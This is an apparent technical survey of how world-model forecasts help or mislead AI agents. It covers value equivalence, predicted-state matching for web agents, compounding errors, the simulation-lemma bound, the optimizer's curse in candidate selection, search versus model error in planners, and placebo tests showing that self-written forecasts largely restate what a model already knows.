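Here $\pi$ is a *policy*, a rule for choosing the action $A$. $S'$ is the next state, $v$ gives each state a value, and $\gamma$ is again the discount factor. Two models are *value equivalent* for a given set of policies and value functions if this calculation gives the same result with both models.

Suppose another shop does ask for confirmation, in a pop-up 90% of the time and on a new page 10% of the time. A world model that reverses those percentages is usually wrong about what the customer will see. But if the pop-up and the page are both worth 0.5 to the agent, the expected value is 0.5 with either set of percentages, so the error doesn't change the decision.

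Grimm and colleagues proved that a model trained to match observed transitions as closely as possible can miss a value-equivalent model, even when one is available. This happens because ordinary training uses some of the model's capacity on details that don't affect value, and a small model can't represent everything. In their experiments on simple navigation and control problems, models trained to preserve values led to better plans than models trained to match transitions, especially when the models were small. Grimm and colleagues see MuZero, the game-playing program that predicts rewards and values but not the next screen, as applying the same principle.

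They also proved that each added policy or value function can only narrow the set of acceptable models, until only a perfect model remains. This limits how much the principle can help a general web agent. A program that plays one game needs only the values for that game, but a web agent's future customer may care about a detail that was irrelevant to every earlier request.

### Forecasts that tell candidates apart

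*How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that a world model meant for decisions should at least correctly predict how changing the action changes what matters to the task. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) turns a similar requirement into a training method called *predicted-state matching*. The researchers searched recordings of web agents and found 7,730 pages where different attempts had taken different actions, which gave them the real results of several actions from the same starting point.

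Training then repeats three steps:

1. The world model reads the page and one action, and writes a forecast in any form it likes.
2. A judge, another language model, reads the forecast and two real pages. One page followed from that action and the other from a different action. The judge isn't told what the action was.
3. The world model earns a reward if the judge picks the right page.

A forecast vague enough to fit both pages would get the reward only by luck. The table shows how often the judge chose correctly on pages not used in training. Guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

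| World model | Correct matches |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no special training | 49.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, no special training | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to write out the whole next page | 47.8% |
| Dreamer-7B, WebDreamer's trained model | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained by matching | 80.8% |

Training Qwen3-8B to write out the whole page made its forecasts less useful for telling actions apart than they were without that training. The model trained by matching learned from the same data, so the large difference between the two comes from the training objective. In one example, the action was a click on a menu for choosing which forum to post in. The matching model correctly predicted that the list of forums would open, while Dreamer-7B predicted that the post would be submitted. An agent that relied on Dreamer-7B's forecast could avoid a harmless click or wrongly treat the task as finished.

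These forecasts also helped a scorer find the best of five actions. A trained 7-billion-parameter scorer ranked the right action first 55.8% of the time without forecasts, 67.6% with whole-page forecasts from another web world model, and 72.7% with forecasts from the matching model. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 full web tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 13.9% of the time as a reactive agent, 21.8% when it chose among five candidate actions without forecasts, and 28.5% when it chose with the matching model's forecasts. Adding forecasts meant 11 more completed tasks, but no agent in this comparison used another model's forecasts, so it's unclear how much of that gain came from the new training method. GPT-4o was also an old model by 2026, and a stronger agent might gain less.

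Predicted-state matching rewards a forecast for distinguishing two pages, even if the difference it identifies doesn't matter. If the page after "Cancel" has a red banner and the page after "Details" doesn't, a forecast that mentions only the banner would earn the reward without revealing that the order is gone. The method teaches a world model to predict differences between outcomes, but the scorer still needs the one relevant to the customer's request.

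### How errors grow with the horizon

If errors are independent, a world model that is right 95% of the time at each step gets ten steps in a row right with probability

$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$.

*Agentic vs. Parametric World Models* (2026) also assumes that errors are independent when it estimates how often a language model's plan will contain at least one false state or invalid action. But real errors are rarely independent. With a 5% error rate per step, the share of ten-step forecasts free of errors could be as high as 95% if the errors all fell in the same few simulations, or as low as 50% if no simulation contained more than one. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, treats independence as a useful starting assumption rather than an established law. It describes actual runs as tending either to go well or to fail badly.

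Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, used CEO-Bench, a simulation of running a company, to measure the decline. Each method had to predict the company's cash, subscribers and similar figures. The researchers lengthened the forecasts by moving the starting point back and keeping the target the same, so the longer forecasts didn't have harder targets.

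| Method | 1 step ahead | 5 steps ahead | 10 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume nothing changes | 90.1 | 74.6 | 59.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7 | 81.3 | 69.5 |
| Trained model, one step at a time | 92.5 | 84.3 | 70.3 |
| Trained model, all steps in one pass | 93.8 | 88.1 | 81.7 |

On one-step forecasts, a method that ignored the action scored only 2.6 points lower than GPT-5.2, so a high score can come mostly from predicting what stays the same.

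In the best method, the model lists the changes that each action causes, all in one pass, and a program applies them to the starting state. The model never has to read its own predicted state as fact. Wang, Gao and colleagues tested the effect of this by inserting a false statement into the starting state. A fictitious loss of $5,000 a week lowered a comparable step-by-step model's scores by 11.1 points on average, and the damage lasted through all ten steps. The one-pass model lost 1.7 points. A false statement about something outside the scored figures had almost no effect on either model.

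The study also continued one shared history with different plans, such as aggressive growth or cost cutting. A useful forecast should be closer to the result of its own plan than to the results of the others. After a correction for how similar the results were, only the one-pass model's forecasts reliably met this standard. Two other trained models did not, although they scored 70.3 and 74.8 at ten steps. The study didn't test whether an agent would make better decisions with the one-pass model.

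### A limit on how wrong a plan's value can be

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) derives the tightest limit on how far a plan's predicted value can be from its real value. Suppose a plan earns between 0 and 1 at each of $H$ steps, and the world model has the correct reward for every state but may assign up to a share $\delta$ of the probability to the wrong next states at each step.

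The first reward comes from the real current state, so it contains no error. After one step, the predicted and real probabilities still agree on a share of at least $1-\delta$. Each further step preserves at least $1-\delta$ of whatever agreement is left, so after $t$ steps the share is at least $(1-\delta)^t$. The expected reward at that point can therefore be wrong by at most $1-(1-\delta)^t$. If $V$ is the plan's real value and $\hat V$ its predicted value, adding up the steps gives

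$|V-\hat V| \;\le\; \displaystyle\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\left[1-(1-\delta)^t\right] \;=\; H-\dfrac{1-(1-\delta)^H}{\delta}$.

With $\delta = 0.05$, the predicted value can be off by at most 0.05 for a two-step plan, 0.15 for three steps and 1.97 for ten steps, where the largest possible value is 10. An older version of the bound, $\delta H(H-1)/2$, gives 2.25 for ten steps. For a hundred steps it gives 247.5, but an error that large is impossible because the plan can't earn more than 100. Lobel and Parr's bound gives 80.1. They attribute the excess to the older proof, which adds a new error of $\delta$ at every step, even after the model has misplaced all the probability.

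An agent that chooses a plan can lose up to twice the bound, or 3.95 over ten steps, because the model's estimate may be too low for the best plan and too high for the one the agent picks.

The bound is exact in the worst case, where every error moves the plan between a state that gives the full reward forever and one that gives none. For most agents it is pessimistic, because many errors confuse states of equal value, and errors that affect all the candidates equally don't change their order. Replanning after each real page also limits the damage, unless an action can't be undone.

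The bound can be too optimistic because it requires the error to stay below $\delta$ for every state and action, whereas researchers usually measure an average. An agent that looks for high scores may favor actions that its world model overrates, an effect related to the *optimizer's curse*.

### Why longer forecasts helped WebDreamer less

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer with GPT-4o on 100 Online-Mind2Web tasks, forecasting one, two or three steps ahead. The agent beat the reactive baseline at every forecast length, but two- and three-step forecasts helped less than one-step forecasts.

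The paper mentions accumulating errors but attributes most of the decline to the actions the model imagined taking next. The model tended to propose whatever action would complete the task, even when the predicted page didn't offer it. As a result, the simulated paths from different first actions all looked more or less right, which made it harder for the scorer to tell them apart.

In the web shop, this could happen as follows:

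| First action | One-step forecast | Imagined follow-up | Two-step forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Details" | A page names the item | Click "Cancel" if it is the lamp | The lamp order is cancelled |
| "Contact us" | An empty message form opens | Click "Cancel lamp order" | The lamp order is cancelled |
| The shop's logo | The home page opens | Click "Cancel lamp order" | The lamp order is cancelled |

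The one-step forecasts are accurate, and "Details" is clearly the best choice. The two-step forecasts make all three actions look equally good, because the model imagines clicking a "Cancel lamp order" button on two pages that don't have one. To prevent this, the program would have to check that each imagined action is possible on the predicted page. More accurate page predictions wouldn't help, since the predicted pages were already right.

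The decline at longer horizons isn't inevitable. With tutorials for the software, R-WoM benefited from forecasts of up to three steps, possibly because the tutorials describe which buttons and menus exist. In the grid game, where every imagined move was legal, searching deeper did no harm when the errors were in irrelevant features, but magnified the effect of errors in relevant ones. The best horizon therefore depends on the world model and the situation, and an agent could choose it separately for each decision.

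## How does a wrong forecast become a confident wrong action?

A wrong forecast can lead an agent to take a bad action that the world model predicted would go well (a *false approval*) or drop a good action that it predicted would go badly (a *false rejection*). In both cases the score can look decisive, because it rates the predicted page and not the chance that the prediction is right. If a forecast describes a page confirming that the lamp order is cancelled, WebDreamer's scorer gives it a 1 whether the forecast is nearly certain or a guess.

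### Both errors in the web shop

Suppose the customer's agent refines its actions as WAC does, with a threshold of 0.5. The shop works as before, and the forecasts and ratings are invented.

| Round | Candidate | Forecast | Is the forecast right? | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Details" beside the first order | A delivery page that doesn't name the item | No | 0 |
| 1 | "Cancel" beside the first order | The shop cancels the order immediately | Yes | 0 |
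| 2 | "Contact us" | An empty message form opens | Yes | 0 |
| 2 | "Cancel" beside the second order | A confirmation page names the item | No | 0.5 |

In the first round, the false forecast for "Details" leads the scorer to write that details pages don't show what the customer ordered. Given this reason, the proposer drops both "Details" links, although the world model forecast the result of clicking only one. In the second round, the world model predicts a confirmation page for the other "Cancel" button. Its forecasts for two identical buttons can differ because WAC's models generate text with some randomness. The rating reaches the threshold, so the agent clicks, and the shop cancels an order that may be for the kettle.

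Shen and colleagues acknowledge that differences between the predicted and the real website can produce poor feedback and worse rewrites, but they don't measure how often this happens.

An agent that wrongly approves an action can discover the mistake by reading the real page, though perhaps too late to undo the action. It gets no such evidence when it wrongly rejects an action, because it never sees the result. WAC discards its written reasons once it acts, but its world model could repeat the mistake the next time the page appears. Even a world model that learns from its errors, like WorldEvolver, gets corrections only for actions the agent has taken.

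Harmful forecasts can look normal. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) compared predicted and real sequences from 26 Atari games. Errors in the predicted score were concentrated at the moments when a game gives a reward or ends, and the predicted images at those moments did not look wrong. A wrongly predicted confirmation page would likewise look much like a real one.

### The optimizer's curse

When an agent picks the option with the highest score, that score is too high on average, even if the scores across all options are right on average. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect for decisions that rank options by estimated value.

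Suppose all the candidates are equally good, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. Each score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest score probably has a large upward error.

| Number of candidates | Average overestimate of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | $0.56s$ |
| 3 | $0.85s$ |
| 4 | $1.03s$ |
| 10 | $1.54s$ |

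Suppose every candidate's true score is 0.3 and the scoring errors have a standard deviation $s$ of 0.2. The highest-scoring candidate then scores 0.47 on average with three candidates and 0.61 with ten. No candidate should pass a threshold of 0.5, but at least one does 40% of the time with three candidates and 82% with ten.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't require equally good candidates or normal errors. Let $\mu_i$ be the true value of candidate $i$ and $V_i$ its score, which is right on average. Let $w$ be the candidate with the highest score and $k$ the one that is truly best. Then

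$V_w-\mu_w \;\ge\; V_w-\mu_k \;\ge\; V_k-\mu_k$.

The first step holds because no candidate is truly better than $k$, and the second because no candidate has a higher score than $w$. The last term averages zero, so the winner's overestimate averages zero or more.

The effect shrinks when the candidates clearly differ, because the best one's higher true value is then usually enough to get it chosen. The next table shows three candidates with evenly spaced true values. It uses the figures from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), because an error in their original simulation made the overestimates too small.

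| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the winner | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0.85s$ | 33% |
| $1s$ | $0.54s$ | 73% |
| $2s$ | $0.21s$ | 92% |
| $3s$ | $0.07s$ | 98% |

If the errors are equally large for every candidate, the one with the highest score is still the best guess, even though its score is inflated. The inflation does harm when the agent compares that score with a fixed threshold or treats it as evidence that an irreversible action is safe.

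The choice itself gets worse when some candidates' scores are more biased than others'. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) points out that picking the highest score then also favours the candidate whose score is biased upward the most.

The optimizer's curse is weaker when the candidates' estimates share errors. Smith and Winkler give the example of two equally good options whose estimates are each either too high or too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, so the chosen option's estimate is too high on average. If the errors always match, both estimates are too high half the time and too low the other half, so the chosen option's estimate is right on average.

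But an error shared by several forecasts can still bias the choice. If the world model predicts that every shop will ask for confirmation, it overrates both "Cancel" buttons equally, which gives them an unfair advantage over "Details", though not over each other. Self-simulation can add to the problem, because the forecast may only repeat the scorer's existing assumptions.

Checking the chosen action with the same world model doesn't remove such a bias. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) describe a similar mistake by business and public policy researchers, who estimate a policy's benefits with a model fitted to data. This method tends to exaggerate the benefits, yet 53 of the 55 papers sampled relied on it.

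### Planners that exploit a model's mistakes

Planners in reinforcement learning may compare thousands of action sequences, which gives them many chances to find one whose reward the model overestimates. They also adjust the sequences to raise the predicted reward, and this can lead to situations absent from the training data. In an early example from 2018, a controller scored well in a predicted video game where the monsters had stopped shooting.

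Yin, Xie and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation*. They used *latent* world models, which predict a numerical summary of the next camera image rather than text. In one task, the agent had to push a T-shaped block into position. One planner executed the average of its best-scoring plans, and another executed its single best-scoring plan. Each planner either chose every small movement separately or held one movement for five steps. The distances are medians, and lower is better.

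| Plan executed | Movements | Tasks solved out of 24 | Predicted distance from goal | Real distance from goal | Movements outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the best | Separate | 17 | 0.089 | 0.147 | 0% |
| Average of the best | Held | 21 | 0.075 | 0.081 | 0.7% |
| Single best | Separate | 11 | 0.123 | 0.278 | 5.6% |
| Single best | Held | 6 | 0.132 | 0.535 | 35.4% |

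In the last row, the agent ended up four times as far from the goal as the model had predicted. Held movements can carry the block a long way in one direction, and the model scored plans too highly when they went beyond anything in its training data. Averaging several good plans kept the movements within the range covered by that data. The two planners also search differently, so averaging may not fully explain the difference in their results. Holding movements helped the single-best planner on two navigation tasks, so it isn't harmful in general.

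A planner can also recheck its best plan before using it. In *Second Thoughts* (Tran and Yu, 2026), the planner searches for the best action sequence, then scores it again with four new simulations. It replaces the agent's usual action only if the predicted advantage is more than twice the variation between repeated simulations of the usual sequence. On three delicate robot-arm tasks, agents trained with the full system succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 32% for agents trained with an unchecked planner. The planner ran only during training, so these results measure what the agents learned, not how well the check works on a single decision. New simulations can expose a plan that scored well by luck, but they use the same model and so repeat its systematic errors.

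### Trying again until something passes

An agent that keeps rewriting its action until one passes gives the world model more chances to make a false approval. If each bad proposal has an independent 10% chance of false approval, the chance of at least one in $n$ tries is

$1-0.9^n$.

If a bad action has a 10% chance of passing on each independent try, the chance of at least one pass is 27% over three tries and 61% over nine. WAC could reach nine tries with three candidates in each of three rounds. It also repeats the forecast and rating for actions it keeps from earlier rounds, so a bad action can fail in one round and pass in the next.

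The 61% figure assumes that the tries are independent. Suppose instead that the world model approves every bad action on 10% of pages and none on the rest. The chance of at least one false approval is then 10%, however many times the agent tries. In a less extreme case, the risk might be 20% per try on half of all pages and zero on the rest. The average risk per try is still 10%, but nine tries give a 43% chance of at least one false approval. The chance could also be higher than 61%, reaching 90% if no two of the nine tries could both produce a false approval.

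Feedback may also change the risk of false approval from one try to the next. A proposer that uses the scorer's objections can fix a real problem, or it can find an action that merely avoids those objections. If the risk rose from 10% to 15% and then 20%, the chance of at least one false approval in three tries would be 39%, compared with 27% if the risk stayed at 10%.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studied repeated selection without a world model. A language model rewrote its own instructions, tested four versions on a small set of questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were improvements, depending on the task and model.

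The test scores still suggested steady progress. With 16 test questions, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on those questions than on 600 others. With 256 test questions, the difference was only 1 to 5 points.

Passing a test makes the overestimate worse when most proposals are harmful. In one of Hu and Tang's examples, a change reduces performance by $e$, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of $e$. The change passes about 16% of the time. When it does, the measurement is too high by $1.53e$ on average, so the change appears to improve performance by $0.53e$ instead of reducing it by $e$. They proved that if all the proposals are equally harmful and each round uses new questions, testing more candidates makes it more likely that one passes. But stricter rules for accepting changes did not reliably produce better final instructions, partly because such rules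 can reject real improvements.

### When more candidates still help

More candidates help if enough of them are good. Let $g$ be the share of proposals that are good, $b$ the chance that a good proposal passes and $a$ the chance that a bad one passes. If tries are independent and the agent takes the first action that passes, the chance that this action is good is

$\dfrac{gb}{gb+(1-g)a}$.

Extra tries make the agent more likely to find an action to take, but they don't change the odds that the action is good, because the formula doesn't include the number of tries. The next table assumes that good proposals pass 80% of the time and bad ones 10%.

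| Share of proposals that are good | One try: good action | One try: bad action | Nine tries: good action | Nine tries: bad action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% | 61% |
| 5% | 4% | 10% | 22% | 51% |
| 30% | 24% | 7% | 75% | 22% |

In the remaining cases no proposal passes, and the result depends on what the agent does next. If it would stop and ask the customer, and 30% of its proposals are good, trying again is worthwhile unless a bad action does more than about 3.4 times as much harm as a good action does good. Cancelling the wrong order could easily exceed that threshold. If the agent must instead take the highest-rated proposal that failed, as WAC does when it reaches its limit, extra tries are more attractive because stopping also risks a bad action.

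This helps explain why Chae and colleagues' web agent did better with nine candidates than with one. Its proposals often included a useful action, and a mistake on a test website affected only that task. When every proposal in the web shop is a "Cancel" button, the first row of the table applies, and more tries can only do harm.

### When other people also act

Forecasting is harder when the result depends on other people's decisions. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, using records of human Diplomacy games and trades on the prediction market Polymarket. Diplomacy's seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe to capture supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and a rules program carries them all out at the same time.

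Let $h$ be the history, $a$ the agent's orders, $b$ the other players' orders and $o$ the next board. The chance of a given board is

$P(o\mid h,a)=\displaystyle\sum_b P(b\mid h,a)\,P(o\mid h,a,b)$.

The first factor is how the other players are likely to act, and the second is how the game responds. Ni and colleagues tested the second factor separately by giving the world model every player's orders. They then gave it only the agent's own orders, the only ones an agent would know in a real game.

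A fine-tuned Qwen3-8B predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given everyone's orders and 20.8% when given only the agent's. In the phases where armies and fleets move, its accuracy with only the agent's orders was 1.8%. Training a smaller Qwen model on 16 times as much data raised its overall accuracy from 59.7% to 88.4% with everyone's orders, but only from 20.1% to 25.4% with the agent's alone. On Polymarket, where a trader's own large order can move the price, Qwen3-8B predicted the direction of the price correctly 65.5% of the time with all the orders and 60.2% with only the agent's.

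The models also predicted differences between actions that had the same result. When a change in the agent's orders left the next board unchanged, Qwen3-8B wrongly predicted a difference 59.6% of the time when given only the agent's orders and 29.4% when given everyone's. An agent comparing these forecasts could prefer one action over another even though both lead to the same board.

To see how this affects a whole plan, Ni and colleagues had an agent play from 500 starting boards, first in the real rules program and then inside each world model. The agent and its opponents all used DipNet, a program that imitates human players. The agent succeeded if it had at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. The researchers then took the orders the agent had chosen inside each world model and replayed them in the real program, where the opponents responded to the real board.

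| World model | Agent's orders only: in simulation | Agent's orders only: replayed | Everyone's orders: in simulation | Everyone's orders: replayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 41.2% | 55.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 82.8% | 42.2% | 55.6% | 50.6% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 61.0% | 38.0% | 18.2% | 34.2% |
| GPT-6-Sol | 83.6% | 39.8% | 41.0% | 41.4% |

The agent succeeded 65.0% of the time when it played directly in the real program. Every world model that was given only the agent's orders made the plans look much more successful than they were. When given everyone's orders, GPT-6-Luna scored low in simulation because it often produced invalid boards, which counted as failures.

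The same DipNet agent succeeded more often inside three of the four models than in the real game, which suggests that those models simulated weaker opposition. The replay is also a harsh test, because the agent followed its simulated orders without looking at the real board, and it would probably have done better if it had replanned each turn. The optimizer's curse doesn't explain the gap between simulation and replay, because the agent made one plan and didn't choose it for its high score.

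In a second experiment, the agent did use forecasts to choose its orders. At each movement phase, it proposed up to ten sets of orders, the world model predicted the board after each, and the agent chose the set predicted to leave it with the most supply centres and surviving units. When the model had everyone's orders, more candidates helped, and with ten the best-trained model did nearly as well as the real rules program. With only the agent's orders, the same model gave almost no benefit. As expected from the optimizer's curse, the predicted gain from the chosen orders kept rising as the number of candidates grew, but the real gain did not.

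The opponents in these tests followed a fixed policy, so results might differ against human opponents. The simulated games still had some value as training data. An agent trained on 1,000 real games succeeded 47.5% of the time. Adding 1,000 simulated games raised this to 53.5%, close to the 54.0% from adding 1,000 more real ones.

The result is less worrying for the web shop, because the shop's response to "Cancel" depends mainly on fixed rules. It would matter more for an agent bidding in an online auction.

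### Model error and search error

Some failures that look like the world model's fault belong to the planner. Yin and colleagues call a failure a *search error* if another planner could have avoided it with the same world model, the same scoring rule and the same amount of computation. They call it a *model error* if no such planner could have. For world model $M$ and planner $P$, the failure rate is

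$F(M,P)=E_{\text{model}}(M)+E_{\text{search}}(M,P)$.

Nobody can test every possible planner, but one better planner $P'$ is enough to show that

$E_{\text{search}}(M,P)\ge F(M,P)-F(M,P')$.

They applied this to three latent world models on pushing and navigation tasks. The models took movements as input in blocks of five, and neighbouring movements in the pushing training data were usually similar. But the standard planner chose each movement at random, so the movements partly cancelled out and the planner rarely tried a long push in one direction. The replacement planner chose one movement and repeated it for the whole block, then executed the average of the best plans.

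The new planner reduced failures from 135 to 61 over 1,188 attempts with the same world models, so at least 55% of the original failures were search errors, or 38% after allowing for chance. The share was 74% in the navigation tasks and 34% in the pushing task. In one navigation task, a newer world model removed two of an older model's 13 failures, while the new planner removed 11.

Search errors include missing a plan that the model scores correctly and choosing one that it overrates, like the long pushes in the earlier table. Replanning more often doesn't necessarily fix these errors. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a planner that looked five steps ahead without observing the real results succeeded in 23% of attempts. Letting it observe the real state and replan after every step raised this only to 30%. Each new plan started from the real state, but the planner still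 had only a short forecast for choosing actions toward a distant goal.

These percentages come from latent world models, so they don't measure how many failures of language-model agents are search errors. The distinction between search errors and forecast errors still applies to those agents. If a web agent's world model correctly predicts an immediate cancellation but the proposer never suggests "Details", a better search could avoid the mistake, but better proposals may not help if the model predicts a confirmation page that doesn't exist. In the project-management simulation, lookahead through a language model scored zero, but that planner also searched fewer steps, so the score doesn't separate the two kinds of error.

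Measuring the split would be harder for language-model agents. Yin and colleagues exclude any planner that brings in knowledge from a second trained model, but a language-model proposer has its own knowledge of websites. Replacing it with a better one could reduce failures without showing that the original search was at fault.

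## Does a forecast tell the agent anything it did not already know?

In self-simulation, the same model writes the forecasts and scores the actions, so a forecast that agrees with the model's existing assessment may just repeat it.

### When agreement counts as evidence

Suppose the web-shop agent is 70% sure that clicking "Cancel" will open a confirmation page. A separate forecaster, which is right 80% of the time and makes unrelated mistakes, also predicts the page. This prediction is four times as likely if the page exists (80%) as if it doesn't (20%), so the agent should multiply its odds by four:

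$\dfrac{0.7}{0.3}\times\dfrac{0.8}{0.2}=\dfrac{28}{3}$.

Those odds correspond to a probability of about 90%. But a forecaster that only repeats the agent's belief would predict the page whether or not it exists, so the second factor is 1 and the agent should stay at 70%. If the forecaster repeats the belief half the time and judges independently the other half, the probability should be 78%.

Measuring how accurate forecasts are doesn't show whether they tell the agent anything new. If a model's beliefs about websites are right 80% of the time and its forecasts restate them, the forecasts will also be right 80% of the time. An agent that treats these forecasts as new evidence counts the same beliefs twice.

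Asking for more forecasts can make the mistake larger. Three independent predictions of the page would justify more than 99% confidence, but three repetitions of the same prediction would still justify only 70%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) analyzes the cases in between, for a checker that an answer has to pass several times. In one example, half the answers are initially right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 30% of the wrong ones. If its mistakes were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five checks would be right. With a correlation of 0.3 between its mistakes, only 95.3% would be right, so the share of wrong answers is about 20 times as high. The wrong answers that survive the early checks are the ones this checker tends to miss, so later checks catch fewer of them.

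Some errors may get past the checker every time. If a share $p$ of the answers are right at the start, and the checker can never catch a share $b$ of the wrong ones, then no number of checks can raise the share of right answers above

$\dfrac{p}{p+(1-p)\,b}$.

With $p=0.7$ and $b=0.2$, the limit is 92%. Han's remedy is a checker that makes different mistakes, such as another kind of model or a software tool.

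These calculations assume that the agent already uses everything it knows. Language models often don't, so writing a forecast could still help by bringing out knowledge the scorer would otherwise overlook, though this needs to be tested in experiments.

### Replacing forecasts with placebos

Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer without forecasts, but not with placebo text in place of the forecasts. Chen and Chen (2026) ran a placebo test on a similar planner in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*.

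The experiment used 1,590 decisions from ALFWorld's household games. At each one, a language model rated four candidate actions from 1 to 9. One came from a conventional planning program that knew where every object was, two were other possible actions, and one couldn't take effect at that moment. A choice counted as correct if it began a shortest route to the goal, which a random choice would do about 26% of the time. Only a short note beside each candidate changed between conditions. The first row of the table gives accuracy without notes, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

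| Note beside each candidate | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7% | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| Generic text, as long as the forecast | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| What the action is meant to achieve | +1.9 | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| The model's own forecast | −1.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| A forecast for a different candidate | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| True outcome with success and failure swapped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |
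| True next observation | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |

The scorers used the notes, since misleading ones lowered accuracy and true observations raised it. But the models' own forecasts had no more effect than generic text.

In a second scoring method, Gemma saw all four candidates side by side and named the best. Its own forecasts raised accuracy from 63.6% to 69.2%, but generic text, used as a placebo, raised it to 70.3%. Without the placebo, the experiment could easily have credited the gain to what the forecasts said.

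### Forecasting the hoped-for outcome

The forecasts mattered mainly for what they implied about *executability*, which is whether an action can take effect in the current state. In one game, Llama had to look at a CD under a desk lamp. It was standing at a garbage can, where it had just seen the CD. Without a forecast, it correctly rated taking the CD highest, at 7.34. Another candidate was going to the garbage can, which does nothing when the agent is already there. Llama forecast that it would arrive and see the CD, which raised this move's rating from 6.82 to 7.47 and put it ahead of taking the CD. With the true observation, "Nothing happens", the rating fell to 5.04.

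Llama forecast success for 86% of the actions that couldn't take effect. Its forecasts mostly described an action's purpose instead of its effect, so they lacked the knowledge it needed. The larger models, Qwen and Gemma, forecast success for 25% and 27% of these actions, but their better forecasts gave them little they could use because they chose an impossible action in fewer than 4% of decisions even without notes. Their forecasts were also more likely to predict the failure when the scorer had already ranked that action last, so they mostly repeated knowledge the models were already using.

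A forecast did help when it came from a model that was better at recognising impossible actions. With Qwen's forecasts, Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points, and the share of its choices that were impossible fell from 20.7% to 12.5%. The same forecasts didn't help Gemma, which was already about as good as Qwen at recognising them. Llama's forecasts lowered the larger models' accuracy by 2.5 to 3.3 points.

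Chen and Chen also told each model to check an action's preconditions before forecasting, for example whether the agent was holding the object it meant to move. Llama then forecast success for only 32% of the impossible actions, but it also predicted failure for a quarter of the possible ones, and its choices didn't improve.

Better forecasting could not achieve the full gain from true observations, because many of those observations revealed what was inside a cupboard or drawer the agent hadn't opened, which a forecaster could only guess. Chen and Chen therefore repeated the test with the newly revealed objects hidden, so that the notes showed only whether and how each action worked. The gain fell from 11.0 to 7.2 points for Llama and from about 8 to about 2.5 points for the larger models. Even perfect knowledge of how the environment works would have helped the larger models only slightly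 at these decisions.

### Over whole games, forecasts helped

Chen and Chen then had Qwen and Gemma play 134 new games of up to 40 steps. At each step, the agent sampled eight actions, kept up to four different ones and took the one with the highest rating.

| How the agent chose | Qwen: games won | Qwen: average steps | Gemma: games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 74.6% | 17.4 | 77.6% |
| Rating actions without notes | 81.3% | 17.3 | 70.9% |
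| With the purpose of each action | 86.6% | 15.8 | 73.9% |
| With recalled observations | 87.3% | 14.7 | 72.4% |
| With its own forecasts | 90.3% | 13.7 | 76.9% |
| With true next observations | 88.8% | 12.7 | 77.6% |

Qwen won 12 more games with its own forecasts than without notes, and two more than with true observations. It was also tested with notes that held only recalled observations. Each note gave what the agent had last seen at the place an action would take it to, or recorded that it hadn't been there. With these notes, Qwen won eight more games than without notes.

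Gemma also improved with forecasts, from 95 games won to 103, but it won 104 as a reactive agent. The forecasts only made up most of the nine-game drop caused by rating actions without notes. If we compared only the two agents that rate actions, we would attribute a gain of 6 points to simulation, although Gemma did as well without the extra work.

Most of what Qwen imagined was false. When it forecast that the object it needed was in a new place and then went there, it found the object 32% of the time. That is twice the 16% success rate of first visits without notes, but the comparison overstates how much the forecasts helped, because the 32% covers only the places where the model most expected to find the object. Across all first visits, the rate rose only from 16% to 19%. Wasted moves changed more, with the share of Qwen's moves between places that returned to somewhere it had already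 been falling from 39% without notes to 32% with forecasts. To forecast a return visit, the model has to write down what it saw there before, which gives the scorer evidence that there is little reason to go back.

In one game, Qwen had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it searched shelves 1 to 12, opened two cabinets and the safe, then searched the same 12 shelves again and failed. With forecasts, it predicted a watch on an armchair and another on a dresser. It went to the armchair, found no watch, kept looking in new places and found one in a drawer, finishing in 16 steps. There was a watch on the dresser, but Qwen never went there.

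Chen and Chen conclude that a self-written forecast restates, at the point of choice, what the model already knows. The 1,590 single decisions typically came at the third step of a game, when there was little history to search and the scorer was already using what it knew. Later in a game, an action such as "go to shelf 1" helps only if the scorer remembers what was on shelf 1, and the forecast puts that information beside the action. Qwen's success fell to 76.1% when each forecast appeared beside the wrong candidate, which supports this explanation.

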